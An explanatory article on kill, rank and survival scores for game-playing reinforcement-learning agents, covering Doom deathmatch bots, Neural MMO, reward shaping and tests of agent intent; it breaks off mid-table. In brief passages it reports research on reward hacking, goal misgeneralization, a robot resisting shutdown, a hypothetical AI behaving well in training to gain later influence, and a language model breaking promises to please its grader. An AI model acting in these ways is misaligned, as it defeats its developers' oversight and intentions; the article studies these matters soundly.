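# Kill, rank and survival rewards in competitive games

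## Three ways to score a fight, and how to tell a goal from a means

Three scoring rules are common in games where software agents can kill one another. The first counts the opponents an agent kills, the second ranks agents by finishing order, with the longest-lasting agent on top, and the third measures how long each agent stays alive. Agents may hunt and shoot each other under any of these rules, so the play can look much the same, but killing relates to the score differently under each. Killing is terminal if the score rewards it directly, instrumental if it helps an agent get what the score rewards, and incidental if it is a side effect that plays no part in why the agent's action was rewarded.

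### Agents, rewards and kinds of game

Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. An episode is one run of the game, from its start to the condition that ends it. At each time step, the agent observes all or part of the game and acts according to its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions. The environment then returns a number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, describes the reward function as something people write to encourage behavior they want. It also quotes the "reward hypothesis", the claim that everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal, and notes that whether this is true depends on what one means by those terms.

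Training usually multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is just below 1, so later rewards count for less. *Neural MMO v1.3* (2020), a paper on a large survival game, treats each agent's lifetime as one episode and gives a reward of −1 at the step of death and 0 at every other step. With γ set to 0.95, an agent that dies at step T gets a discounted total of −0.95^T, which is about −0.60 for death at step 10 and −0.08 for death at step 50. The agent therefore scores higher the longer it lives, even though it gets no reward for surviving a step.

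The games come in three broad formats. In a deathmatch, the players usually fight as a free-for-all, and a killed player respawns, or returns to the same match. Doom is the standard research example. *Arena* (2019), a paper on a toolkit for training many agents at once, describes Doom's deathmatch as running for a fixed time and then ranking the players by kills minus suicides. Last-agent-standing games limit or remove respawning, and the match continues until only one player or team has lives left. Battle royale games combine this format with scavenging for equipment on a large map.

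Open-ended survival games have no such finish line. *Neural MMO* (2019) introduced a game in which agents appear along the edges of a generated map, compete for food and water, and may fight. The version in *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts 128 agents on a map and gives them melee, ranged and magic combat, skills to level up, and a global market for buying and selling items. In that version, an agent competes with its neighbors for water, and may also kill them or sell them items.

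A game's format and its scoring are separate choices. The 2019 game rewarded time alive, while *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (2023) added a fog from battle royale games and ranked its entrants by a sparse score, which gives points only rarely. A designer could also run a deathmatch and reward players for staying alive.

### The scores in one notation

Take a match with n agents. Let K_i be the number of opponents that agent i gets credit for killing, and S_i the number of times it kills itself. Let T_i be the time step at which it dies, or the last step of the match if it is still alive then. The three scores are:

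- Kill score: K_i − S_i
- Survival score: T_i
- Rank score: the number of rivals j with T_j < T_i

Doom players call the kill score frags. *ViZDoom Competitions* (2018) records Doom's definition of a suicide as any death from damage that a bot's own actions caused, so if a bot kills itself with a badly aimed rocket, the death counts against it.

Agents usually receive survival scores step by step. *Neural MMO* gives an agent a reward of 1 for each time step it stays alive, so the undiscounted total is the length of its life. With discounting, a life of T steps earns (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), which is smaller but still rises with T. The rank score runs from 0 for the first agent to die to n − 1 for a sole survivor, and a common variant rewards only the sole survivor. Both the survival score and the rank score assume that an agent dies once. In a game with respawn there is no single T_i, so a designer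 who wants to use either score needs another convention.

A made-up match shows how much the scores can differ. Four agents, A to D, play without respawning for at most 300 steps. A kills B at step 100 and C at step 200. D hides until step 250, kills A, and survives to the end.

| Agent | Kill score | Survival score | Rank score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 250 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 200 | 1 |
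| D | 1 | 300 | 3 |

A wins on kills, and D wins on survival and rank. Survival and rank always order the agents in a single match the same way, since both depend only on when the agents die. But an agent's rank score depends directly on when other agents die, while their deaths can affect its survival score only by changing how long it lives. If B had lived to step 220, for example, C's rank score would have dropped from 1 to 0 while its survival score stayed at 200.

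### When an agent intends an outcome

An agent's actions do not always show which of their results were ends and which were means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) illustrates this with a choice of food. Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste, in which case eating vegetables is an end in itself, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant should cook her more vegetables in the first case and look for a healthier ice cream in the second.

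Rewarding a means as if it were a goal can do a lot of damage. Marklund and colleagues build a world with three states. The agent waits in a common state with reward 0, passes through an intermediate state with reward -1, and reaches a goal with a large reward M, then returns to the common state for another long wait. Suppose a designer encourages the agent by giving it a reward of M/20 for being in the intermediate state. If the wait lasts about a hundred steps, the full circuit averages roughly M/100 per step, while staying in the intermediate state gives M/20 per step. The agent that maximizes this reward therefore stays there, and by the original measure it loses 1 at every step, the worst result possible. Designers often reward means on purpose, because extra rewards along the way help an agent learn a goal that it would rarely reach by chance. This is called reward shaping.

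Sorting kills into ends, means and side effects requires a test of the agent's reasons, not just its behavior. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines one. An agent intended an outcome of its action if a different action would be just as good for the agent were the same outcome guaranteed under it. Loosely, the agent intended the outcome if it would have no reason left to act as it did once the outcome was going to happen anyway.

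In their opening example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would no longer want to set the fire if he could have the money without it. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to set the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. Foreseeing a result therefore doesn't by itself make it intended. Ward and colleagues deliberately leave out indirect intent, a wider legal notion that includes almost certain side effects.

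The same reasoning applies to a survival game. Suppose an agent drinks a pool dry and a rival dies of thirst. If the rival had been certain to die anyway, the agent would still have needed the water, so the death was incidental. Now suppose the agent kills the rival in order to drink undisturbed. If the rival had been certain to die anyway, the agent could have avoided the fight and its risk, so it intended the death.

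The test counts the means to a goal as intended, along with the goal itself. A coffee-fetching robot, for example, has to get beans, run the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before the coffee arrives. If any of these steps were certain to happen anyway, the robot could drop it from its plan, so the test counts each step as intended. This meets one of Hal Ashton's requirements for a definition of intent suited to algorithms, that whoever intends an end also intends the steps necessary to reach it. The test therefore separates incidental kills from intended ones, but it does not distinguish terminal kills from instrumental ones. Telling those apart requires checking whether the scoring formula includes the kill itself or only something that a kill can bring about.

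Intent also depends on what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues use an old example from philosophy. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to murder him when he gets nervous, loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend that act to kill him. A stray shot that kills an unseen player in a deathmatch is similar, and a kill score rewards it like any other kill.

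#### Several reasons at once

The simple test fails when an agent has more than one reason to act. Suppose Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, wants her friends to think well of her, and values the tax deduction. No single benefit would be enough to make her give, but if one were guaranteed without her gift, the other two might still be enough. The simple test would then wrongly class the guaranteed benefit as unintended. Ward and colleagues therefore test sets of outcomes. An outcome counts as intended if it belongs to a set where guaranteeing every outcome would make the alternative just as good, and guaranteeing any smaller part of the set would not. The last condition excludes side effects, such as the charity's newsletter that Alice also starts to receive, because guaranteeing the rest of the set would have the same effect.

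The full definition compares the agent's policy π with an alternative π′ and a set of outcomes Y:

expected utility under π ≤ expected utility under π′ with Y fixed as π would have brought it about

If the inequality holds and Y is as small as it can be, the agent chose π over π′ in order to bring about Y. The definition also ties Y to particular circumstances. For example, a spy sends signals to lure submarines into minefields, but one signal never arrives, and the submarine picks a course at random and sails into the mines anyway. The spy did not intentionally cause that, since it would have happened whatever the spy sent. Similarly, an agent does not intentionally cause a rival's death if the rival was going to starve whatever the agent did.

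Agents often kill for several reasons at once, so a kill can be both terminal and instrumental. For example, an agent may shoot a rival to earn a kill reward, take the rival's ammunition, and pass safely through a corridor.

#### An older distinction, and its difficulty

Philosophers have argued for centuries about the distinction between means and side effects, mostly to decide which harms are permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the distinction to Thomas Aquinas, who held that an act of self-defense can have two effects, saving one's own life and killing the attacker, and that the defender intends only the first. The standard modern example compares a terror bomber, who kills civilians to break the enemy's will, with a tactical bomber, who aims at a military target but foresees the same number of civilian deaths.

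Permissibility is not at issue in a game, but one difficulty from that debate still applies. In what philosophers call the problem of closeness, some harms are so closely tied to the agent's means that it is hard to say whether the agent intends them. An agent might shoot a rival that is blocking a doorway. It needs the doorway clear, not the rival dead, but if shooting is the only way to clear a doorway, there is no practical difference between the two in play. Judgments of intent can also be biased. Joshua Knobe's experiments found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it, and the word "kill" tends to provoke disapproval. A test based on guaranteed outcomes is less prone to this bias than a judgment by eye.

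### Tracing the path from action to score

Everitt, Carey and colleagues worked out a related idea with diagrams in *Agent Incentives* (2021), before Ward and colleagues wrote. They draw a decision problem with one node for the agent's decision, one or more for its utility, and others for the other relevant variables, with arrows from cause to effect. Roughly, an agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if influencing that variable through its decision would change its utility, apart from the decision's other effects. A diagram allows for such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through the variable to the utility.

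Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. The posts change the user's opinions, which change what the user clicks on, so the system may have an incentive to shape opinions. They remove this incentive by basing utility on the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The posts may still change opinions, but there is no longer an arrow from opinions to utility, so any such change is a side effect.

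Ward and colleagues prove that intention obeys the same rule. If an agent intentionally causes an outcome, a chain of arrows runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. For any diagram with such a chain, some choice of numbers makes the agent intend the outcome. Intention still differs from an incentive, because intention depends on why the agent chose its policy, while an incentive depends on what the best policies could gain or lose by controlling the variable.

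For a kill, the relevant chain runs from the agent's action through the rival's death to the agent's score. The last arrow can come from the scoring formula or from the game. The rank formula includes the rival's time of death, T_j, so the arrow exists in any game. The survival formula includes only the agent's own time of death, T_i, so the chain exists only if the rival's death changes how long the agent lives, for example because the rival shoots at the agent or eats food it needs. The diagram does not show how strong an incentive is or whether it favors killing the rival, since on a map with a market the agent may do best to keep its rival alive.

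### Two working questions

For checking a score against an actual game, two plainer questions are handier than the formal definitions. They are this text's own shorthand, not part of Ward and colleagues' test:

1. Does the agent gain if someone else kills the rival?
2. Does the agent gain if the rival had never been in the game?

Here, an agent gains if its expected score, once it has adapted its play to the change, is higher than it would be with the rival alive and playing.

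A hunter who earns a bounty for each fox they shoot gains nothing if a neighbor shoots the fox or if there never was a fox. A poultry farmer gains in both cases, because the farmer wants the hens to survive. A runner whose prize grows with the number of rivals beaten gains when a rival drops out halfway, but not when a rival never enters.

Answering no to both questions fits the hunter, but also a passer-by who has no interest in foxes, and only the pay rule distinguishes the two. Answering yes to both shows that the agent is better off without the rival, but not that it should attack, since a fight may harm the agent more than the rival's absence would help it. Mixed cases also exist, such as a bounty hunter who keeps hens. The second question also helps somewhat with closeness, because an agent that would have been just as well off with an empty doorway has no use for the death as such.

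### What the score leaves open

Anyone can work out what a score rewards from its formula and the rules of the game. What an agent trained on that score comes to want is a separate question, because training strengthens whatever in the network led to the rewarded action, and quite different things can lead to the same action. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training selects among motives, describes three kinds of AI that could all earn top reward. One pursues reward itself, or something close to it. Another pursues some long-term aim and behaves well in training because that gives it influence later. A third has a mix of narrower drives that together happen to fit the training tasks.

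*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an example close to a survival game. In its Monster Gridworld, an agent earns 1 for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. Shields earn nothing, but a monster that runs into a shielded agent disappears along with the shield. One agent was trained in 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always around, and then played for 200 steps. The reward was correct throughout, but once the monsters were gone this agent kept collecting shields and so got fewer apples. Another agent, trained in 100-step episodes that included stretches without monsters, largely stopped collecting shields when they were no longer useful.

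In Keys and Chests, a maze game from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents earn reward only for opening chests, and each chest takes a key. The agents trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When they were moved to mazes with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) helps explain why training does not correct this. In most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that valued keys for their own sake would play almost like one that valued only chests. It would make long detours in levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, but it wouldn't lose reward for them during training if it never trained on such levels.

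The same could happen to an agent rewarded for time alive on a crowded map. If killing its neighbors nearly always prolonged its life in training, it might keep killing where that no longer helps. Under its score, killing would still be only a means of staying alive, even if the agent had come to prefer killing for its own sake.

Researchers have to experiment on a trained agent to find out what it is after. Ward and colleagues adapt their definition into a test in which they guarantee an outcome in advance and see whether the agent changes what it does. They apply it to CoinRun, a platform game whose coin normally sits at the far right of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of an agent trained on the normal levels, it still carried on to the end of the level, so by this test it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change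 course. The test assumes that the agent and the experimenter share a causal picture of the situation, and it can give the wrong answer. For example, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user claimed to know them already. A naive reading is that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user, but it may equally have refused because the new prompt named the explosive and so alerted it to what it was translating.

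Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, faced the same difficulty with language models. A model that pursues high scores from its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, behaves just like one that pursues its developers' intentions, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended. So they trained separate copies of a model on documents that made opposite claims about what the grader rewards. A late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, broke an explicit promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time after training on documents in which it rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint of the same run, the figures were 40% and 24%.

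## Counting kills: Doom deathmatch

The best-documented kill score in AI research comes from Doom, a first-person shooter released in 1993. In 2016 researchers at Poznan University of Technology released ViZDoom, a version of the game that programs can play from the pixels on the screen. That year and the next, they ran the Visual Doom AI Competition, in which bots fought each other in deathmatches and the bot with the most frags won. *ViZDoom Competitions*, their account of the contests, lists every bot's kills, suicides and deaths, so readers can work out how the bots would have ranked if the same matches had been scored differently.

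### The 2016 rules

Entrants could train their bots however they liked, including on data a human player never sees, such as the distance to every point in view. During the contest, a bot received only the picture on the screen, including the health and ammunition readouts. The game ran in real time at 35 frames per second, so a bot that took too long to choose an action missed frames.

Each of the two tracks had twelve ten-minute matches. A bot started each match as far as possible from the other players. When it died, it respawned immediately, again far from the others, and could not be hurt for the first two seconds. The organizers added up each bot's frags over the whole track. Frags are kills minus suicides, so a bot lost none when an opponent killed it.

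Track 1 used one map that the entrants knew in advance, and rocket launchers were the only weapon. The map was cramped, so the blast from a rocket hitting a nearby wall could kill the bot that fired it just as easily as an opponent. Track 2 used three maps the bots had never seen. They started with pistols and had to find better weapons.

Nine bots entered Track 1, but a match could hold only eight. One bot therefore sat out each of the first nine matches, and the two with the worst results sat out the last three. The leading bots apparently played 11 matches each, for a total of 110 minutes per bot.

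### What frags leave out

F1, by Yuxin Wu and Yuandong Tian, won Track 1. IntelAct, by Alexey Dosovitskiy and Vladlen Koltun, won Track 2. Arnold, by Guillaume Lample and Devendra Singh Chaplot, came second in both.

| Track | Bot | Kills | Suicides | Frags | Deaths | Kills minus deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F1 | 597 | 38 | 559 | 413 | 184 |
| 1 | Arnold | 532 | 119 | 413 | 217 | 315 |
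| 2 | IntelAct | 297 | 41 | 256 | 83 | 214 |
| 2 | Arnold | 167 | 3 | 164 | 5 | 162 |

F1 died almost twice as often as Arnold in Track 1 and still won comfortably. The last column shows the scores with one frag subtracted for every death, whoever caused it. Softmax's *vizdoom deathmatch*, a team version of the game for AI agents, uses a similar rule. With these scores, Arnold would have won Track 1 by a wide margin, while IntelAct would have kept first place in Track 2 because its lead in kills was bigger than the number of extra deaths it had. The recount assumes that the bots would have played the same way, which is doubtful, since a team that expected deaths to lower its score would probably have trained its bot differently.

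Arnold died five times in Track 2, but three of those deaths were suicides, so opponents killed it at most twice in two hours. It survived because Lample and Chaplot had hardcoded it to crouch all the time, not because it had learned caution. No bot in 2016 could aim up or down, so many shots passed over its head. The organizers also suspected that the other bots had never met a crouching player in training and didn't know how to respond.

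The other bots were decent at aiming and shooting but poor at defense and escape, and none of them tried to dodge missiles. The rules gave them little reason to learn these skills. A bot that died lost its position and any equipment it had picked up, but in Track 1 it respawned with a rocket launcher. A badly wounded bot might even have been better off letting an opponent kill it, since players in Doom normally respawn with full health.

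### A price on dying

For 2017 the organizers made every dead bot wait ten seconds before it could respawn. They said they wanted bots to also pay attention to survival "instead of reckless killing", and to limit the frags that strong bots collected from weak ones. The scoring formula stayed the same, but a dead bot now lost time it could have used to earn frags.

The results allow a rough estimate of what that time was worth. Marvin, a bot by Ben Bell, won Track 1 with 248 frags and 213 deaths in ten 10-minute matches.

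- Time spent dead: 213 × 10 seconds = 2,130 seconds, or 35.5 minutes
- Time spent alive: 100 − 35.5 = 64.5 minutes
- Frags per living minute: 248 / 64.5 ≈ 3.8
- Frags lost per death: 3.8 × 10/60 ≈ 0.6

A suicide reduced the bot's expected score by about 1.6 frags, because the bot lost the usual point as well as playing time. The estimate is a little too high for deaths in the last seconds of a match, and too low when the bot lost good equipment. It also assumes that Marvin would have scored at its average rate during the ten seconds it missed, which may not be true.

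Dying hurts a skilled bot more, because a bot that kills faster misses more frags while it waits to respawn. Arnold2, an updated Arnold, finished second with 245 frags and 291 deaths. It spent 48.5 minutes dead and scored about 4.8 frags per living minute, well above Marvin's rate, but lost by three frags because it had 13 fewer minutes to play. Marvin was better at collecting supplies. It picked up 354 medikits and 272 pieces of armor, against 216 and 35 for Arnold2, and it died the least even though opponents hit it more often than they hit any other bot. Under this rule, bots survived in order to kill, whereas agents are usually thought to kill in order to survive.

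Human players, rather than the wait, may have taught Marvin to look after itself by collecting supplies. Bell first trained it on recordings of human games and then against Doom's built-in bots.

#### Would the wait have changed the 2016 result?

Suppose a bot earned F frags and died D times in T seconds of play with immediate respawning. If it kept the same rates while alive, a wait of w seconds would leave it with

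F / (1 + wD/T)

frags in a contest of the same length. With T at 6,600 seconds, a ten-second wait cuts F1's total in the first Track 1 from 559 to about 344, and Arnold's from 413 to about 311. F1 still wins. The wait would have to be about 20 seconds for Arnold to draw level. The formula ignores the fact that there would be fewer living targets on the map at any moment, which would lower everyone's total.

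Comparing the two years' results doesn't show what effect the wait had, because too much else changed at the same time. The organizers disabled crouching and held an elimination round that kept weak bots out. All nine bots in Track 1 now played in the same match. Entrants could also train against the previous year's winners, and Track 2 moved to five smaller maps, where the bots met more often.

F1 shows the difficulty, because the organizers entered it again in 2017 as a baseline. It fell from 559 frags to 164 and finished fifth. Part of the drop came from the wait after each death, since F1 died 290 times and so spent about 48 of its 100 minutes dead. But it also scored only about 3.2 frags per minute alive, down from 5.1, and died 5.6 times per minute alive, up from 3.8. Better opponents are the most likely explanation for these worse rates, though the other changes may have contributed.

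The bots also did not become noticeably more careful. Suicides remained common in Track 1, mostly because bots fired rockets at walls. Suicides decided the winner in Track 2. Arnold4, a sibling of Arnold2, and YanShi, a bot by Dong Yan and three colleagues, each made 275 kills, but YanShi killed itself twice and lost by 275 frags to 273. YanShi died less often, 186 times to Arnold4's 220, but its only benefit from this was extra playing time.

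### Opponents as a source of points

A credited kill is terminal under this score because the formula counts it directly. Less obviously, the two working questions show that the score gives an agent no incentive to remove its rivals from the game.

The agent usually doesn't gain when another player kills a rival, because that player gets the frag and the agent can't reach the rival until it respawns. If the rival was about to kill the agent, though, the agent benefits by staying in play. That benefit was worth very little in 2016 and roughly half a frag or more in 2017.

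A bot does not gain from the absence of a weak rival, because it loses the kills it could have made against that rival. In 2016, the bots in Track 1 made 2,836 kills between them. AbyssII, which finished seventh, died 542 times, including 99 suicides, so its opponents collected 443 kills from it, about 16% of the total. If each death had been permanent, a match of eight could hardly have produced more than seven kills, and the whole track more than about 80.

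An agent that wants frags would therefore turn down a weapon that removed AbyssII for good. It does best if it kills AbyssII often and AbyssII keeps coming back. Like the bounty hunter in the earlier example, who had no use for a fox that someone else had shot, the agent needs to make the kills itself, but it also needs a lasting supply of opponents.

The worst player doesn't always give its opponents the most kills. Ivomi came last in Track 1 with −578 frags, but it killed itself 727 times, which left only 111 kills for its opponents. Opponents killed Arnold, one of the best players, 98 times.

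Strong rivals are a harder case. Arnold made 532 kills in that track, so it was both killing the other bots and taking targets they could have shot. A bot might well have scored more without Arnold on the map, especially if each death had kept it out of play for ten seconds. A rival's absence helps an agent if the agent loses more frags to that rival, through deaths and competition, than it gains by killing it. The agent may then have an instrumental reason to kill a dangerous rival, on top of the frag, though under these rules a kill removes the rival for only a few seconds.

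Respawning also encourages spawn camping, in which players wait where others respawn to kill them. The distant respawn points and two seconds of invulnerability made this harder in 2016. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026), a team deathmatch modeled on the arena fights in World of Warcraft, goes further by preventing enemies from seeing or targeting agents for three ticks of the game clock after they respawn. Dead agents respawn in waves every five ticks, and each kill earns the killer's team one point, or two in certain parts of the map.

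Because credit for a kill matters, players can also compete over who gets it. Softmax subtracts a frag for killing a teammate. Without that penalty, a player could deny the enemy a point by shooting a teammate who was about to die anyway.

### The rewards that trained Arnold

Kills are a poor signal to learn from. An untrained agent has to find an enemy, aim, and hit it with a slow rocket before it receives any reward, and by then it has taken so many actions that the learning algorithm can hardly determine which of them mattered. In *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lample and Chaplot (2016) describe how this problem affected their first agents, which fired constantly and relied on enemies walking into the line of fire. A small penalty for using ammunition made no difference, and with a large one the agents never fired.

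They ended up with two neural networks. An action network takes over when an enemy is in view and there is ammunition left, and a navigation network steers the rest of the time. The action network's reward has these parts:

- a gain for each kill and a loss for each suicide, as in the score
- a gain for picking up health, weapons or ammunition
- a loss when its health drops
- a loss for each shot

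The navigation network trains on a map without enemies, and its reward doesn't include kills. It gains reward for picking up items and for the distance it covers, and loses reward for walking on lava.

The rewards for health and ammunition are reward shaping, which carries the usual risk that the agent will collect items instead of pursuing kills. The designers relied on kills being valuable enough to prevent this. The split also helped because, when Lample and Chaplot trained a single network for the whole task, it tended to become a "camper", staying in one area and waiting for enemies.

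Lample and Chaplot judged their agent mainly by its ratio of kills to deaths. They knew that a camper can do well on that ratio by hardly ever dying, so they reported kills as well. On the known map, in 15 minutes against Doom's built-in bots, the two measures disagreed:

| | Without navigation network | With navigation network |
|---|---|---|
| Items collected | 14 | 46 |
| Kills | 167 | 138 |
| Suicides | 15 | 10 |
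| Frags | 152 | 128 |
| Deaths | 36 | 25 |
| Kills per death | 4.64 | 5.52 |

The navigation network improved Arnold's kill-to-death ratio on that map but lowered its competition score by 24 frags. On a small map full of bots, an agent meets targets wherever it stands, so collecting health packs mostly takes time away from shooting. On unfamiliar maps, where the agent started with a pistol and had to find better weapons, navigation raised kills from 32 to 43 and cut deaths from 10 to 6.

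Lample and Chaplot also report that their agent beat human players. In five-minute matches against 20 people, it averaged 8 kills and 6 deaths, while the humans averaged 5.5 kills and 11.2 deaths. These were average players, however. One of the competition's organizers could, with some effort, consistently beat every bot entered in 2017.

Kanervisto, Scheller and colleagues (2021), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games*, tested several similar techniques in a single-player Doom scenario where monsters keep appearing and the agent is rewarded for killing them. A standard learning agent averaged less than one point. Splitting it into a navigator and a fighter raised the average to about three. IntelAct's designers instead trained their bot to predict how quantities such as its health and ammunition would change after each action. Its goal was a weighted sum of those predictions,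 so they could change the goal by adjusting the weights, without retraining the bot.

### Two ways to select a killer

In *Sample Factory*, Petrenko, Huang and colleagues (2020) trained Doom agents at a much larger scale, using a system that processes more than 100,000 frames of play per second on one machine. Their method has two layers, whose goals can differ.

In the inner layer, each agent learns from rewards during a match. It gains reward for kills, damage to opponents and new weapons, and loses reward for dying and for switching weapons too often. The outer layer is population-based training. Eight agents train side by side, and the system compares them every five million frames. It makes small random changes to the weaker agents' settings, including how much each reward counts, and replaces some of the worst agents with copies of better ones. The measure it uses to compare agents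 determines which agents and reward settings it keeps.

Petrenko and colleagues compared agents that trained against Doom's scripted bots by their total number of kills. Wins would have been useless as a measure, because these agents soon won every match. Agents that trained by self-play, in one-on-one duels against other members of the population, got 1 for outscoring the opponent and 0 for a draw or a loss.

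The two measures value an additional kill differently. By total kills, a duel that ends 30–25 is ten times as good as one that ends 3–2, and an agent that already leads by ten still benefits from the next kill. By the second measure, both duels count as 1, and a 30–31 loss counts as 0. At the level of selection, kills are now only a means of finishing ahead of the opponent, whose own kills now matter too. A kill that breaks a tie in the last minute can decide the result, but extending a safe lead adds nothing, and an agent that is one kill ahead may do best to hide. In the inner layer, the agent still receives a reward for every kill.

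Against the scripted bots, the first group averaged 34.7 frags to 3.6 in four-minute duels. That is about one kill every seven seconds, which is possible only because the opponent respawns. The researchers then matched the best agent from each group in 100 duels. The self-play agent won 78, lost 3 and drew 19. This result is weak evidence about the two measures, because the agents had also trained against different opponents. Petrenko and colleagues attributed the result to the losing agent having adapted too closely to one kind of enemy.

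### Doom agents since then

Researchers still cite the early deathmatch bots. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) names F1 as its notable example for Doom, and *Do We Need Transformers to Play FPS Video Games?* (2025) cites Lample and Chaplot for strong deathmatch results. The competition began to move away from deathmatch in 2018, when the organizers switched Track 1 to single-player levels. Newer Doom agents often fight the game's monsters, so their scores can't be compared with scores from 2016 and 2017.

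*From Game Generation to Game Playing* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a model called Script2Play on four such maps. The model was trained on about 150 hours of automatically generated play in Minecraft and Roblox, and never on Doom. It averaged 12.9 points, compared with 11.3 for GPT-5 and 14.5 for Game-TARS, a larger model trained on far more play. On two of the maps, the instruction was only to kill enemies, but a player there also has to find health and ammunition to keep going. Script2Play scored 17.0 on one of them and 4.1 on the other. Liu and colleagues attribute its trouble on these maps partly to the unstated subgoals and partly to its lack of memory, since it sees one frame at a time and has no record of where it has already looked.

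In *Playing DOOM with 1.3M Parameters*, Golchinfar, Vaziri and Marquardt (2026) recorded both kills and survival in an arena where monsters close in from every side. They turned each frame into a grid of text characters and gave it to five models. One was a tiny model trained on two hours of one person's play. The other four were general language models, none of them among the strongest of 2026. Each episode lasted at most 525 steps, about a minute.

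| Model | Episodes | Average steps survived | Frags per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized model | 10 | 388 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10 | 104 | 0 |
| Nemotron-120B | 5 | 88 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3 | 87 | 0.7 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 10 | 81 | 0.8 |

The four language models' ranking by frags is the reverse of their ranking by survival. With so few episodes and such small differences, the order in the middle could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o-mini's record is more striking because it outlived the other three without killing anything, and did so again when the researchers slowed the pace of decisions. Golchinfar and colleagues interpret this as a default to self-preservation. But their prompt gave the models no objective. GPT-4o-mini also spent most of its time turning on the spot and took more than half a second over each decision, so it may have been unable to aim.

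The specialized model came first on both measures. Monsters never stop coming in that arena, so a player that can shoot them lives longer.

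## Kill bonuses in games that are won another way

In a Doom deathmatch, the score consists of kills. In Dota 2, a game for two teams of five, players also kill each other, but a team wins only by destroying the ancient, a building in the enemy base. Killed players respawn after a wait. A match lasts about 45 minutes, or about 20,000 decisions for an AI player, so a reward for winning comes very late. Researchers therefore usually use reward shaping, which adds rewards for events during the match, and kills are an obvious choice. Shaping can change which strategy is best, though one kind of added reward never does.

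### Which extra rewards are harmless

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the condition. Give every state s of the game a number Φ(s), its potential, and each time the agent moves from state s to state s′, add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward, where γ is the discount factor. Any policy that was best without the addition is still best with it, and the reverse, whatever function Φ is.

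This is because every potential between the first and last states is added once and subtracted once, so over an episode of T steps the discounted sum of the additions is γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0). If the final state has potential zero, only −Φ(s_0) remains, which the agent cannot influence. Every policy's total shifts by the same amount, so near-best policies also keep their rank.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, use the example of a bicycle on a short road. Each move earns −1, except the final move to the goal, which earns 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 for every move toward the goal. A move forward and a move back then earn 3 − 2 = 1 together, and the bicycle can repeat them forever, so it does better by never arriving. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every move away from the goal, the added reward becomes potential-based,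 and going back and forth earns −2, as it did originally. Something similar happened in a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm. They rewarded an agent for riding toward a goal without punishing it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 meters in radius around its starting point.

A flat bonus of b per kill has the same flaw wherever players respawn. To match a potential, the state with the enemy dead would need a potential b higher than the state with the enemy alive, and the agent would have to lose b when the enemy respawned. With a flat bonus the agent loses nothing at the respawn, so it can collect b for killing the same enemy again and again, and a team that could end the match may earn more by prolonging it.

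Removing respawning doesn't fix this. A designer could set the potential Φ to b times the number of enemies killed so far, so that each kill earns b (ignoring discounting). But the final state must have the same potential however the match went, so the agent must lose all its kill bonuses on the last step. If it keeps them, a slow win with five kills earns more than a quick win with none.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward that doesn't meet this condition can make a worse policy come out best, unless one assumes something further about the game. A kill bonus may still do no harm, either because it is too small to matter or because the best way to win involves the same kills anyway. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give an example of a bonus that is too large. A robot soccer player rewarded for reaching the ball may collect so much of that reward that scoring goals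 hardly counts.

The theorem concerns one agent in a fixed environment, so it covers a match only while the opponents keep playing the same way. Klassen points out that a good potential is an estimate of how much reward the agent can still expect from a state. If the only real reward is 1 for a win, this expected reward is the chance of winning. A kill would then earn a bonus equal to the change it made in that chance. The bonus would be zero in a match already decided, and negative if chasing the victim left the team's own base open.

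### OpenAI Five's reward table

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions, Team OG, in April 2019. They modeled its reward loosely on potential-based shaping and note that the guarantees do not apply. The team wrote most of it at the start of the project, from its members' knowledge of the game. These are some of the main entries:

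| Event | Reward | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning | 5 | Whole team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Whole team |
| Own death | −1 | That hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The killer |
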